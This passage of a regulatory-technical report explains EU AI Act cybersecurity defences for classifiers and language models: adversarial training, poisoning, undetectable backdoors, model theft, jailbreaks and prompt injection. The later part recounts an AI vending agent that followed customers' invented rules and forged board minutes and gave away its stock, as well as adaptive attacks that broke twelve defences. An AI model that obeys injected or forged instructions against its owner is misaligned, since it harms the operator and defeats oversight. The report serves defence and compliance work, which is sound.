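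7. After disclosure, check whether people with the same score still turn out equally well. If many more applicants reach the threshold but a larger share of them default, they are probably faking something. If they repay as well as before, they have probably improved, and the lender has no reason to raise the bar.

The following table applies the procedure to a lender.

| Item | Can applicants change it? | What to disclose |
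|---|---|---|
| Prediction target: default within two years | No | Everything |
| Age of oldest account | Not quickly | The feature and roughly how much it counts |
| Payment record over two years | Yes, by paying on time | The feature, its importance and how to improve it |
| Card balance on one date | Yes, cheaply and briefly | The feature, after replacing it with a yearly average |
| Stated income | Yes, by lying | The feature and the fact that the lender checks it |
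| Signs of forged documents | Yes, once forgers know them | That checks exist, but not how they work |

The lender withholds full details only of its methods for detecting forgeries. An applicant who was refused can still learn which facts counted against her, correct any that are wrong and find out what would improve her chances.

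## Defending classifiers and scoring systems against poisoning, crafted inputs and extraction

A lender can deal with applicants who lie by checking payslips and looking for forged documents, but it also needs defences against people who attack the model itself by corrupting its training data, crafting inputs that cause errors, or using its outputs to copy it. Article 15(5) of the AI Act covers all of these attacks but does not specify which defences work.

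### The draft European standard

CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's standards organisations, are writing a standard to fill this gap. They issued the draft, *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282), in May 2026. Under the draft, a provider first determines the circumstances in which its system operates, then identifies the vulnerabilities specific to AI and the threats that could exploit them, judges the risks, and selects measures. For each kind of attack in Article 15(5), the draft has separate headings for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. "Control" means limiting the consequences of an attack over time, so that the system can keep running at an acceptable risk.

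Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), recommends a similar procedure in a non-binding guide and illustrates it with a system that decides applications for public aid. Applicants type in their own data, and the model was trained on ten years of past decisions. The provider, a small company, uses ordinary office software to list its assets and everyone who has access to them, including its own staff. It identifies two main threats. An applicant might find a pattern of entries that produces an approval, and an outsider might work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, even though the data were anonymised. The provider therefore checks for entries outside the expected ranges, trains the model on crafted inputs and uses differential privacy, which limits what can be learned from the model about any one record.

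The table gives examples of measures for each of the five aims. They come from common practice, and the final standard may require others.

| Aim | Poisoned data | Crafted inputs | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Restrict who can add or relabel data | Train on crafted inputs | Return less detailed answers |
| Detect | Compare new data with older data | Flag inputs unlike the training data | Look for unusual series of queries |
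| Respond | Stop retraining | Send the case to a person | Slow down or block the account |
| Resolve | Remove the bad data and retrain | Retrain with the new attack included | Remove the output that leaked |
| Control | Keep an older model ready for use | Require a second check for serious decisions | Cap what one customer can query |

AESIA counts a broad range of people as attackers, including legitimate users who use a system for illicit purposes and provider staff who have access they should not have. This supports reading "unauthorised third parties" as describing what people do. The European draft does not settle whether that reading is correct, since it uses "unauthorized third parties" in its introduction and "malicious third parties" in its definition of cybersecurity.

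The draft's definition of an adversarial example is narrower than the Act's, because it covers only small changes to a typical input. The phishing pages that attackers had cropped or blurred might fall outside it. The draft also defines "model evasion" without that limit, so a provider that prepared only for invisible changes to pixels would be taking a risk.

If a technique in the standard is "not reasonably attainable", CEN-CENELEC would let the provider use alternative measures that it can justify in its technical documentation. Many credit scorers, for example, consist of decision trees, which have no gradient, so the usual way of training on crafted inputs does not work for them. The lender could instead verify the features that are easiest to fake. It should justify this by showing that the alternative stops the same attack, not just that the standard technique was inconvenient.

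The standard is not yet in force. Germany's standards body, DIN, published the draft as *Artificial intelligence* (2026) and took comments until 15 July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry gave 12 January 2027 as the expected publication date. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explained that the two organisations would skip the usual final vote on delayed AI standards if the consultation went well, and would deal with the comments in the next version. The first edition may therefore contain problems that reviewers have already reported.

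Following prEN 18282, the draft cybersecurity standard, will give providers a presumption of compliance only once it is published and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission has already cited EN 18286, on quality management, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as the first published standard supporting the Act. EN 18286 took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, but it covers how a company organises its work and does not replace prEN 18282. Until the cybersecurity standard is ready, providers have to use the research to judge the defences.

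### Training on crafted inputs

The best-tested defence against crafted inputs is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it the right answers. Madry, Makelov and colleagues set out the standard method in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average error on the training data small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average of the worst errors small:

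minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L measures how wrong the model is about an image x whose correct label is y, and δ is the attacker's change, which must stay within the budget ε. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so the developer approximates it.

1. Take a batch of training images and shift each one at random within the budget.
2. Calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the error.
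3. Move every pixel a short step in the direction that increases the error, and cut back any change that exceeds the budget.
4. Repeat the last two steps several times. Madry and colleagues used seven rounds on small colour photographs.
5. Adjust the model's weights so that it labels the altered images correctly, then start again with the next batch.

Adversarial training with seven rounds of attack takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. Madry and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. An ordinary network classified 95.2 per cent of the unaltered images correctly, but only 3.5 per cent under attack. After adversarial training, it got 87.3 per cent of the unaltered images right and 45.8 per cent under attack.

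Larger models and artificially generated training images have improved these results. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached about 94 per cent accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 74 per cent under a standard set of strong attacks. *MeanSparse* (Amini and colleagues, 2024) raised accuracy under attack to 75 per cent. It also reached 62 per cent on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, against attacks that could change each pixel by only half as much. These were the leading published results at the time. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that with further scaling, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90 per cent. People did no better on the attacked images, because some of the changes had made the original label wrong.

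Adversarial training mainly helps providers meet the duty to prevent attacks by "adversarial examples or model evasion". To persuade an assessor, a provider should report accuracy with and without an attack, using an attack budget based on what an attacker could do to its system. The attacks should be designed for that particular model. A high score against tiny pixel changes is weak evidence of resistance to stickers, rotated images or false entries in a form, because resistance to one kind of change often does not carry over to another.

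### What robustness costs in accuracy

Madry and colleagues' network made 127 mistakes per 1,000 unaltered images, compared with 48 for the ordinary one. Whether that is worth it depends on how often attacks happen. If q is the share of inputs that someone has attacked, the trained network is more accurate overall only when

45.8q + 87.3(1 − q) > 3.5q + 95.2(1 − q)

which requires q to be above about 16 per cent. The better models of 2024 lower this threshold. If an ordinary classifier gets 99 per cent of unaltered images right and none under attack, a model with 94 and 74 per cent comes out ahead once about 6 per cent of inputs are attacks. Few hospitals will see tampering on that scale. The calculation treats all mistakes as equal, however, and an attacker chooses the mistakes that pay best. A face-recognition system at a border may need adversarial training even if only one traveller in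 10,000 attacks it.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for the trade-off in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). They imagined data with one strong feature, which indicates the right answer with probability p and which a small change cannot reverse, and a great many weak features. Each weak feature says almost nothing alone, but together they identify the answer almost perfectly. An attacker who shifts all of them slightly can make them point the other way. In this setting, any classifier that errs on at most a share d of ordinary inputs has a robust accuracy of at most

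d × p / (1 − p)

If the strong feature is right 95 per cent of the time, a classifier with 99 per cent accuracy on ordinary inputs can get at most 19 per cent right under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95 per cent of the time with or without an attack, so the developer must choose between higher accuracy on ordinary inputs and higher accuracy under attack.

Accuracy and robustness may not conflict on real data. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) found that the closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different categories differed by about 0.21 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, while attacks are usually limited to changes of 0.03. A classifier could therefore be both accurate and robust on those images, and the loss of accuracy would come from the training methods. But all the leading methods available to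 providers now still reduce accuracy somewhat. A provider that accepts this loss should show which patients or applicants it affects, because an average can hide a large drop for a small group.

### Guarantees from random noise

Adversarial training gives no proof that a stronger attack will fail. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter provided one kind of proof in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Their method adds different random noise to many copies of an input, runs the classifier on each, and returns the most common answer. An attacker's small change has little effect on this vote, because the noisy copies of the original and altered inputs largely overlap.

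Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that the classifier gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The winning answer then cannot change as long as the attacker's change is smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two converted values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

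R limits the overall size of the change (the ℓ2 distance), with brightness measured from 0 to 1. With R at 0.64, an attacker could change one colour value of one pixel by 0.64, or make smaller changes across the whole image. A small photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and the attacker could change all of them by nearly 3 steps out of 255 without changing the answer. The guarantee does not cover changes of 8 steps, the size commonly used to test adversarial training, which would require an R of about 1.74.

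Within the radius, the guarantee holds against any attacker, including one who knows everything about the model. It also applies when the system receives an image that has already been altered. If the system certifies a radius of 0.64 around a scan, and an attacker changed that scan by less than 0.64, the original would have produced the same answer. That answer may still be wrong for both scans, since the certificate only shows that it is stable. The certificate does not cover a model that someone poisoned beforehand, or changes larger than the radius, which cropping or rotating an image can cause.

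The provider also has to estimate pA from a sample of noisy copies, which adds statistical uncertainty. If 900 of 1,000 copies give the same answer, a cautious estimate that is right 99.9 per cent of the time reduces the radius from 0.64 to about 0.55. With 100,000 copies, the radius is about 0.63, but the system has to run its model 100,000 times for one image.

More noise gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise, as Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet show. The last two columns give the share of images that the system both labelled correctly and certified to that radius.

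| Noise (σ) | Accuracy without attack | Certified to 0.5 | Certified to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% |

Later work made the method more practical. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used an image-generating model to remove the noise before classifying each image, and certified 71 per cent of ImageNet images to a radius of 0.5.

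Like adversarial training, this method is meant to prevent evasion. An assessor would want to see the certified accuracy at the radius that matters for the product, the confidence level and the number of noisy copies. The provider must also run the product with the same noise and voting procedure, because the certificate does not apply to the underlying classifier. For most products, explaining why an attacker would stay within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 will be harder than producing the certificate.

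### Weak defences in official advice

Official guidance sometimes recommends defences that have been broken. Against evasion, AESIA recommends adding randomness to inputs, keeping the model's gradients small, and "defensive distillation", which trains a second network on the probabilities produced by the first. Carlini and Wagner defeated defensive distillation in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017), with attacks that succeeded on every image they tried. The technique had made the gradient hard for attackers to use, but it had not removed the errors that the gradient helps them find.

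Many other defences had the same fault. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference and found that seven relied on hiding the gradient. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. Where a defence altered inputs at random, for instance, they designed a change to the input that worked on average across the random alterations.

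AESIA also advises providers to avoid widely used models where possible, since attackers can practise on them. This may slow an attacker, but an unusual model has had less outside scrutiny, and an attacker can often train a substitute to practise on. AESIA adds that a system should remain secure even if its source code becomes public, which is a better principle. It also tells providers to follow new research and test their models with current attack tools, and those who do will find that some of the recommended techniques fail.

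For detection, AESIA suggests a separate network trained to recognise crafted inputs, alarms for low-confidence answers, and checks for inputs unlike the training data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner got past ten detection methods by designing attacks with the detector in mind, though detectors can still catch attackers who don't take this step.

Detectors also inconvenience honest people. Suppose an aid office receives 10,000 applications, ten of which are attacks, and its detector catches nine of the ten but also flags 1 per cent of honest applications. It then flags about 109 applications, of which about 100 are honest. That may be acceptable if a person reviews each flagged application within a day, but not if the system rejects them automatically. The provider should therefore tell an assessor how often the detector misses attacks, how often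 it flags honest applications, and what happens after an alarm. The last of these also covers the duty to respond.

### Poisoned training data

AESIA recommends keeping bad data out by restricting who can edit the training set, recording every change, and looking for unusual records or shifts in the data. It warns providers to investigate outliers before deleting them. A statistical filter may flag an applicant with eight children and three part-time jobs as an error, and a model trained without such people will assess them inaccurately.

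Another of its suggestions is to reject data with a negative impact. The provider trains the model with and without each new item and discards any item that makes the model noticeably worse. Nelson and colleagues tried this on their poisoned spam filter, and it caught all the dictionary messages. It did not work against the attack on a single future email, because a provider cannot measure the harm to a message that has not arrived. Retraining a large network to test each item would also take far too much computation.

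A study published in October 2025 by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that a very small amount of poisoned training data can be enough to corrupt a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Larger models received proportionally more training text. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each consisting of the start of an ordinary document, a short trigger phrase and a passage of random words. They wanted the trigger to make the models produce gibberish.

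They trained 72 models in all, including some with half or twice the usual amount of text, and repeated each set-up three times to allow for chance. The attack was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents but worked reliably with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text, yet the attack worked about as well on it as on the smallest model, which was trained on less than a twentieth as much clean text. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the text. The researchers found a similar pattern when they poisoned the data used to fine-tune finished models. Fine-tuning is closer to what most providers of high-risk systems do.

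The study tested gibberish output, which is easy to teach and fairly harmless, and its largest model was much smaller than today's leading ones, so it does not show that 250 records would corrupt a credit scorer. The researchers also put the documents into the training set themselves, whereas a real attacker has to get them past the developer's filters. That step can be cheap, though. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated that $60 spent on expired domains would have let them control 0.01 per cent of the images in either of two popular datasets, or about 40,000 images in the smaller one.

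If a fixed number of documents is enough to poison a model, checking a random sample is almost useless. If the largest model's training text consisted of documents of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there would be 260 million of them. An inspector who read 4,000, the minimum in China's standard, would have about one chance in 260 of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents. To have a 95 per cent chance, the inspector would need to read about 3 million, and would also have to recognise a poisoned document when it appeared.

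Records of where data came from are more useful, provided that they show how much any one outsider could have contributed. In this example, a limit of 0.1 per cent per unknown source would still allow 260,000 documents from a single source. A provider should therefore also limit the number of items per source and treat websites with the same owner as one source. If it discovers an attack, it can use the same records to identify what to remove before retraining. An attacker who controls many apparently unrelated sources can still get past provenance checks.

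Defenders can also set a mathematical limit on what a few bad records can do. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. Each added record can affect only one model, so if 40 of 50 models would approve a loan and 10 would refuse it, 14 poisoned records could at worst reduce the vote to 26 against 24, and the loan would still be approved. The drawback is that each of the 50 models learns from only a fiftieth of the data. On CIFAR-10, the method could guarantee its answers for half the test images against at most nine inserted images.

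An assessor should ask the provider to run a trial in which it poisons its own training data in increasing amounts and reports how many poisoned records it takes to change the model's behaviour. The provider can then compare that number with how many records a customer, contractor or member of the public could add unnoticed.

### Tampered models

A provider that builds on someone else's model has to trust whoever trained it. AESIA recommends checking downloaded models before use, scanning the surrounding software for known vulnerabilities, and running tests designed to reveal backdoors. One such test, STRIP, overlays different images on an input image and compares the model's answers. The answers should vary for a normal image, but a hidden trigger may keep producing the same one. The test misses triggers that stop working when something covers them.

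Testing a model by querying it cannot rule out a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that a malicious supplier can build a backdoor using a digital signature, the technique that proves who sent a message. Only inputs that carry a valid signature trigger the backdoor. To find such an input, someone who can only query the model would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure.

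For model poisoning, evidence about the supplier matters more than a clean test result. An assessor could ask who trained the model, on what data, who could change the files afterwards, and what audit terms the contract contains. For a serious use, the provider can limit the damage by comparing the model's answers with those of a second model from an unrelated supplier. A trigger planted in one model is unlikely to work on both, although both may have been trained on the same poisoned public data.

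### Copying the model and exposing its data

Copying a simple model can take very few queries. Many credit scorers use logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability p. Working backwards gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

for a model with 20 features. The outsider knows the features x and receives p, which leaves 21 unknown numbers. Twenty-one suitable queries produce 21 equations, and solving them reveals the whole model. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used this method on commercial services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016).

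Query limits hardly help here, because few services could limit customers to 20 requests. They work better for deep networks, which usually take far more queries to copy. AESIA recommends setting limits per user, device or internet address and slowing down or blocking suspicious sources. An attacker can get around these limits by spreading queries over many accounts. The limits may also block legitimate customers, such as a hospital that sends a weekend's scans on Monday morning, unless the provider agrees a higher limit with them in advance.

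Less detailed answers give an attacker less information per query. A lender can round 73.418 per cent to 73, or return only "approved" or "refused". With rounded answers, the 21 equations give only approximate weights, and the attacker needs more queries to correct them. Tramèr and colleagues showed that attackers can still extract models that return only a category. Less detail also makes the system less useful to honest customers. A doctor would treat a 51 per cent chance of a tumour differently from a 99 per cent chance, but a system that returns only a category could show the same word for both. Rejected applicants are still entitled to a meaningful explanation, so a lender cannot use security as a general reason to tell them nothing.

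These measures help meet the duty to prevent confidentiality attacks, and monitoring queries helps meet the duty to detect them. The provider can support its choice of measures by using several accounts to try to copy its own model within the permitted number of queries, then reporting how often the copy agrees with the original. If a copy built from 500 queries agrees on 98 per cent of cases, the query limit gives little protection against copying.

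Protecting the people in the training data requires something else. A model is often more confident about records it learned from than about new ones, and an attacker can use this to guess whether a person was in the data. Differential privacy limits the clue by making sure that one record hardly affects the trained model. For any possible result S of training, and any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, the usual definition requires

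P(training on D gives S) ≤ eᵇ × P(training on D′ gives S) + δ

Here b is the privacy budget, which researchers usually write as ε, and δ is a very small allowance for failure, unrelated to the δ in adversarial training. During training, the developer calculates how each record would change the model, shrinks any change above a fixed size, sums the changes and adds random noise before updating the weights.

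A smaller budget gives more protection. If an attacker starts with even odds that someone was in the data, and δ is negligible, a budget of b limits the attacker to guessing correctly at most eᵇ/(1 + eᵇ) of the time. This is 52 per cent for a budget of 0.1 and 73 per cent for a budget of 1. For a budget of 8, which is common in research, it is 99.97 per cent, so the formal guarantee gives almost no protection, even if real attacks are much less accurate. The provider also has to state what counts as one record. If a patient has five scans in the data and a budget of 1 applies to each scan, the patient's budget is 5.

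The noise makes the model less accurate. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) reports 81.4 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 and no outside data, while ordinary models get well over 95 per cent. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) found that small groups lose the most accuracy, because the model learns about them from few records and the noise obscures these. An assessor should therefore ask for accuracy by group, along with the budget, the unit of protection and the results of an actual attempt to identify training records.

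Differential privacy does not prevent someone from copying a model. A perfect copy of a differentially private model gives the training data the same protection and is equally useful to a competitor. A provider whose medical model was trained on rare cases may need differential privacy most, while a lender may care more about query limits.

### Combining defences in one system

Defending a model against one attack can also make another easier. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) found that adversarial training and similar methods increased an attacker's advantage in identifying training records by up to 4.5 times. These methods had made the model's predictions stable around each training example, which made those examples easier to recognise. A provider should therefore repeat its privacy tests after strengthening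 its model against crafted inputs.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre paper *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023) argues that a system with an imperfect model can comply if other measures reduce the risk enough, because the cybersecurity requirement applies to the whole system. The paper analysed the 2021 draft, but the requirement has the same scope in the final Act. For example, if a tumour detector accepts only images that the hospital's scanner has digitally signed, an attacker on the network cannot alter pixels without breaking the signature. This avoids the loss of accuracy that adversarial training would have caused. An assessor would then examine who holds the signing keys and whether any other route leads to the model.

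This approach is harder for a system that must accept inputs from strangers. A bank usually cannot get applicants' documents signed at the source, and a camera in a public place records whatever people wear. The Joint Research Centre acknowledged that some high-risk systems based on new AI techniques may be unable to meet the requirement. The provider would then have to narrow the system's purpose, leave the decision to a person who can check the facts independently, or keep the system off the market.

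## Defending language models and agents against jailbreaks and prompt injection

A language model usually has to read whatever people send it, whereas a hospital can reject scans that its own scanner has not signed. The risk grows when a company turns the model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or an ordering system, so that it can carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. Someone who manipulates an agent may get money, files or goods, rather than just a bad answer from a chatbot.

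### The vending machine that gave everything away

In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let an agent run a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. The agent, a customised version of Anthropic's Claude model, had instructions to make a profit. It ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers in the office chat. The journalist Joanna Stern described the results in an article republished by To Vima.

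The agent followed its rules when it had only a handful of customers, but then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One of them exchanged more than 140 messages with the agent, until it announced a day of free goods. Another told the agent to stop charging, citing a company rule he had made up, and it cut every price to zero. The agent also approved buying a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

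Anthropic replaced the model with a newer one and added a second agent as "CEO" to supervise the first. A journalist then presented forged board minutes suspending the CEO's powers, and everything became free again. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the CEO had already had mixed results in the company's own offices. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the CEO approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and the number of refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses, so the CEO was a poor check on the first agent.

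The newsroom trial was a deliberate stress test. Anthropic had added no special defences against jailbreaks, and the model had fewer safeguards than the public versions of Claude, so the losses are weak evidence of how a well-defended agent would perform. Competence improved faster than resistance to manipulation, which is the more useful finding. With newer models and better tools, Anthropic's office shops mostly stopped losing money, but staff who set out to trick the agent still succeeded.

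### Why text is harder to defend than images

The agent received its owner's instructions, the customers' messages and the forged minutes as parts of one long text. Markers show where each part came from, and developers train models to give the owner's part more weight, but this is learned behavior that nothing enforces. Database software solved a similar problem long ago by sending commands and data separately, so a customer's name can never run as a command. A language model has to interpret the data to use them, so any sentence it reads may act as an order. Long conversations make this worse, because the owner's instructions become a small part of the whole. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested this as one reason for the agent's collapse.

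Defenders of image classifiers assume that an attacker will change the input only slightly. That assumption works poorly for text, so a guarantee like the one from random noise would not cover most of the attacks that matter.

Attacks on text are also harder to automate than attacks on images. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) explain that simple programs that need little computation break image defences more reliably than any person can, but that people still do better against language models. One well-known program needs 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to produce an attack of about 20 tokens. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the researchers' automated search succeeded in 69 per cent, while the participants together succeeded in all of them.

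Adversarial training is the best defence available for images, and it works because the developer can generate a nearly worst-case attack at every step of training. A developer who cannot do that for text can only train the model on attacks that somebody has already found.

### What the EU's Code of Practice asks

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test and protect those models, but gives little detail. Independent experts supplied the detail in a code of practice published in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can show that they comply with the Act by following it. Other companies have the same legal duties but must show compliance in another way.

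In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) puts the total at 24 and notes that Meta has refused to sign. The safety chapter matters to only some of these companies, since its drafters assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have models with systemic risk.

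Commitment 5 deals with misuse. Measure 5.1, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires safety mitigations that suit how the provider releases the model and are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. A fine-tuning attack retrains a model so that it stops refusing. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20.

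The measure lists possible mitigations that signatories can choose from, including refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and access for vetted users only. What counts as "sufficiently" robust depends on the systemic risks at stake. Every signatory must consider at least four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. A provider therefore needs stronger safeguards if its model could be of real help to a weapons maker. The four risks do not include minor losses, such as when someone persuades an AI-run vending machine to give away a PlayStation.

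Under Commitment 6, signatories must provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for their models and their physical infrastructure", to prevent theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. This security also helps keep safeguards against misuse in place. Filters and account checks usually run on the provider's servers, so someone who steals the model's weights can run the model without these protections and fine-tune it to stop refusing harmful requests.

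Each signatory must state which attackers it intends to withstand, including insiders. Appendix 4 sets out measures for doing so:

- a register of every device and location where the weights are stored
- encryption with at least 256-bit security
- multi-factor authentication, with a check at least every six months on who has access
- limits on how fast data can leave through interfaces to unreleased weights
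- background checks on staff who could read or change the weights
- isolated environments that reduce the risk of a model copying itself out

A signatory may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective. An auditor can still check most of the listed measures one by one, which is not possible with a requirement to be "sufficiently robust".

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than one that anyone can download, because a thief would gain little from stealing it. It also stops applying when the provider publishes the weights. Measure 5.1 still applies then, but the provider can no longer rely on filters or account checks, since users can run the model without them.

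### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, a team with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but had tested them on fixed lists of known attacks or with general-purpose attack programs.

| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
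|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Add an optimised instruction that discourages harmful answers | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Train the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Train the model to ignore instructions in data | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Train the model to resist injection when it acts as an agent | 96% |
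| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Screen text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Check whether the input disrupts a hidden test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Run the agent again without the user's request and compare its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

A fixed set of attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time against MetaSecAlign, and as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. A developer who ran only those tests would have had no warning that other attacks could succeed more often.

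The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested them differently. The researchers also gave themselves ample computing power and, for the detectors, let the attacking program see the detector's confidence score, which a real attacker may not have. They still consider detectors useful against unskilled attackers. The contest is stronger evidence of whether a defence can be trusted, because the participants had limited information and still beat every defence they faced.

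Refusal training shows a model many harmful requests together with the refusals it should give. This teaches the model to recognise requests like those in the training set, but an attacker can write requests unlike them.

Prompt injections are also hard to distinguish from legitimate text. A request for a weapon recipe is suspicious anywhere, but an instruction to delete a temporary file could be an attack or a normal office notice. Many of the successful injections looked like such notices, so a detector strict enough to stop them would also block a lot of legitimate text.

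### How long commercial safeguards hold

Filters work better when they only have to recognise a few dangerous subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters of this kind that Anthropic researchers built for a Claude model. In an automated test, the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and increased computing by about 24 per cent. Anthropic then invited the public to break a demonstration version. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels within a week, and one of them found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a range of forbidden requests.

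The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but that finding them had become harder for some models and subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, describes a case where the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models released about six months apart.

This protection is uneven. In one case Davies reports, jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content, which suggests that developers had concentrated on the worst risks. Models with downloadable weights were about 15 times easier to break. More capable models were not much safer, as differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. Davies concludes that the gains come from engineering effort, so a provider cannot expect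 its next model to be harder to jailbreak just because it is more capable.

Seven hours of expert work will deter a casual user but not a well-funded group. Automation may also make expert time a less useful measure. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, instead estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. Newer models have since appeared, but the gap shows how much safeguards differed between companies at the same time.

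All four developers had signed the safety chapter of the EU's code. A cheap jailbreak does not prove a breach, because a signatory may argue that its model would add little to what a criminal could do anyway. That argument is harder to make for a model near the frontier. Under the code, appropriate measures will also often have to match at least the state of the art. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that developers already use in their products, so a company that lacks one would struggle to argue that the defence was not feasible.

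### Watching accounts

Many filters check one exchange at a time, so a user can evade them by splitting a harmful project into steps that each look harmless. A provider can respond by reviewing an account's activity over days or weeks, then limiting how quickly it can send requests, asking the user to verify their identity, or closing the account.

*Disrupting the First Reported AI-orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a group, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the group through monitoring in September 2025. Over the next ten days, it closed the group's accounts and warned the victims. This ended the campaign, but the group had already broken into a few of its targets. A provider also cannot tell from the cases it catches how many it misses.

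Monitoring is of little use against indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants text on a web page and may never open an account, so the unusual activity appears on the victim's account. Providers cannot monitor a downloaded model. Monitoring also requires the provider to keep and examine conversations, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows only as far as necessary.

### Limiting what an agent can do

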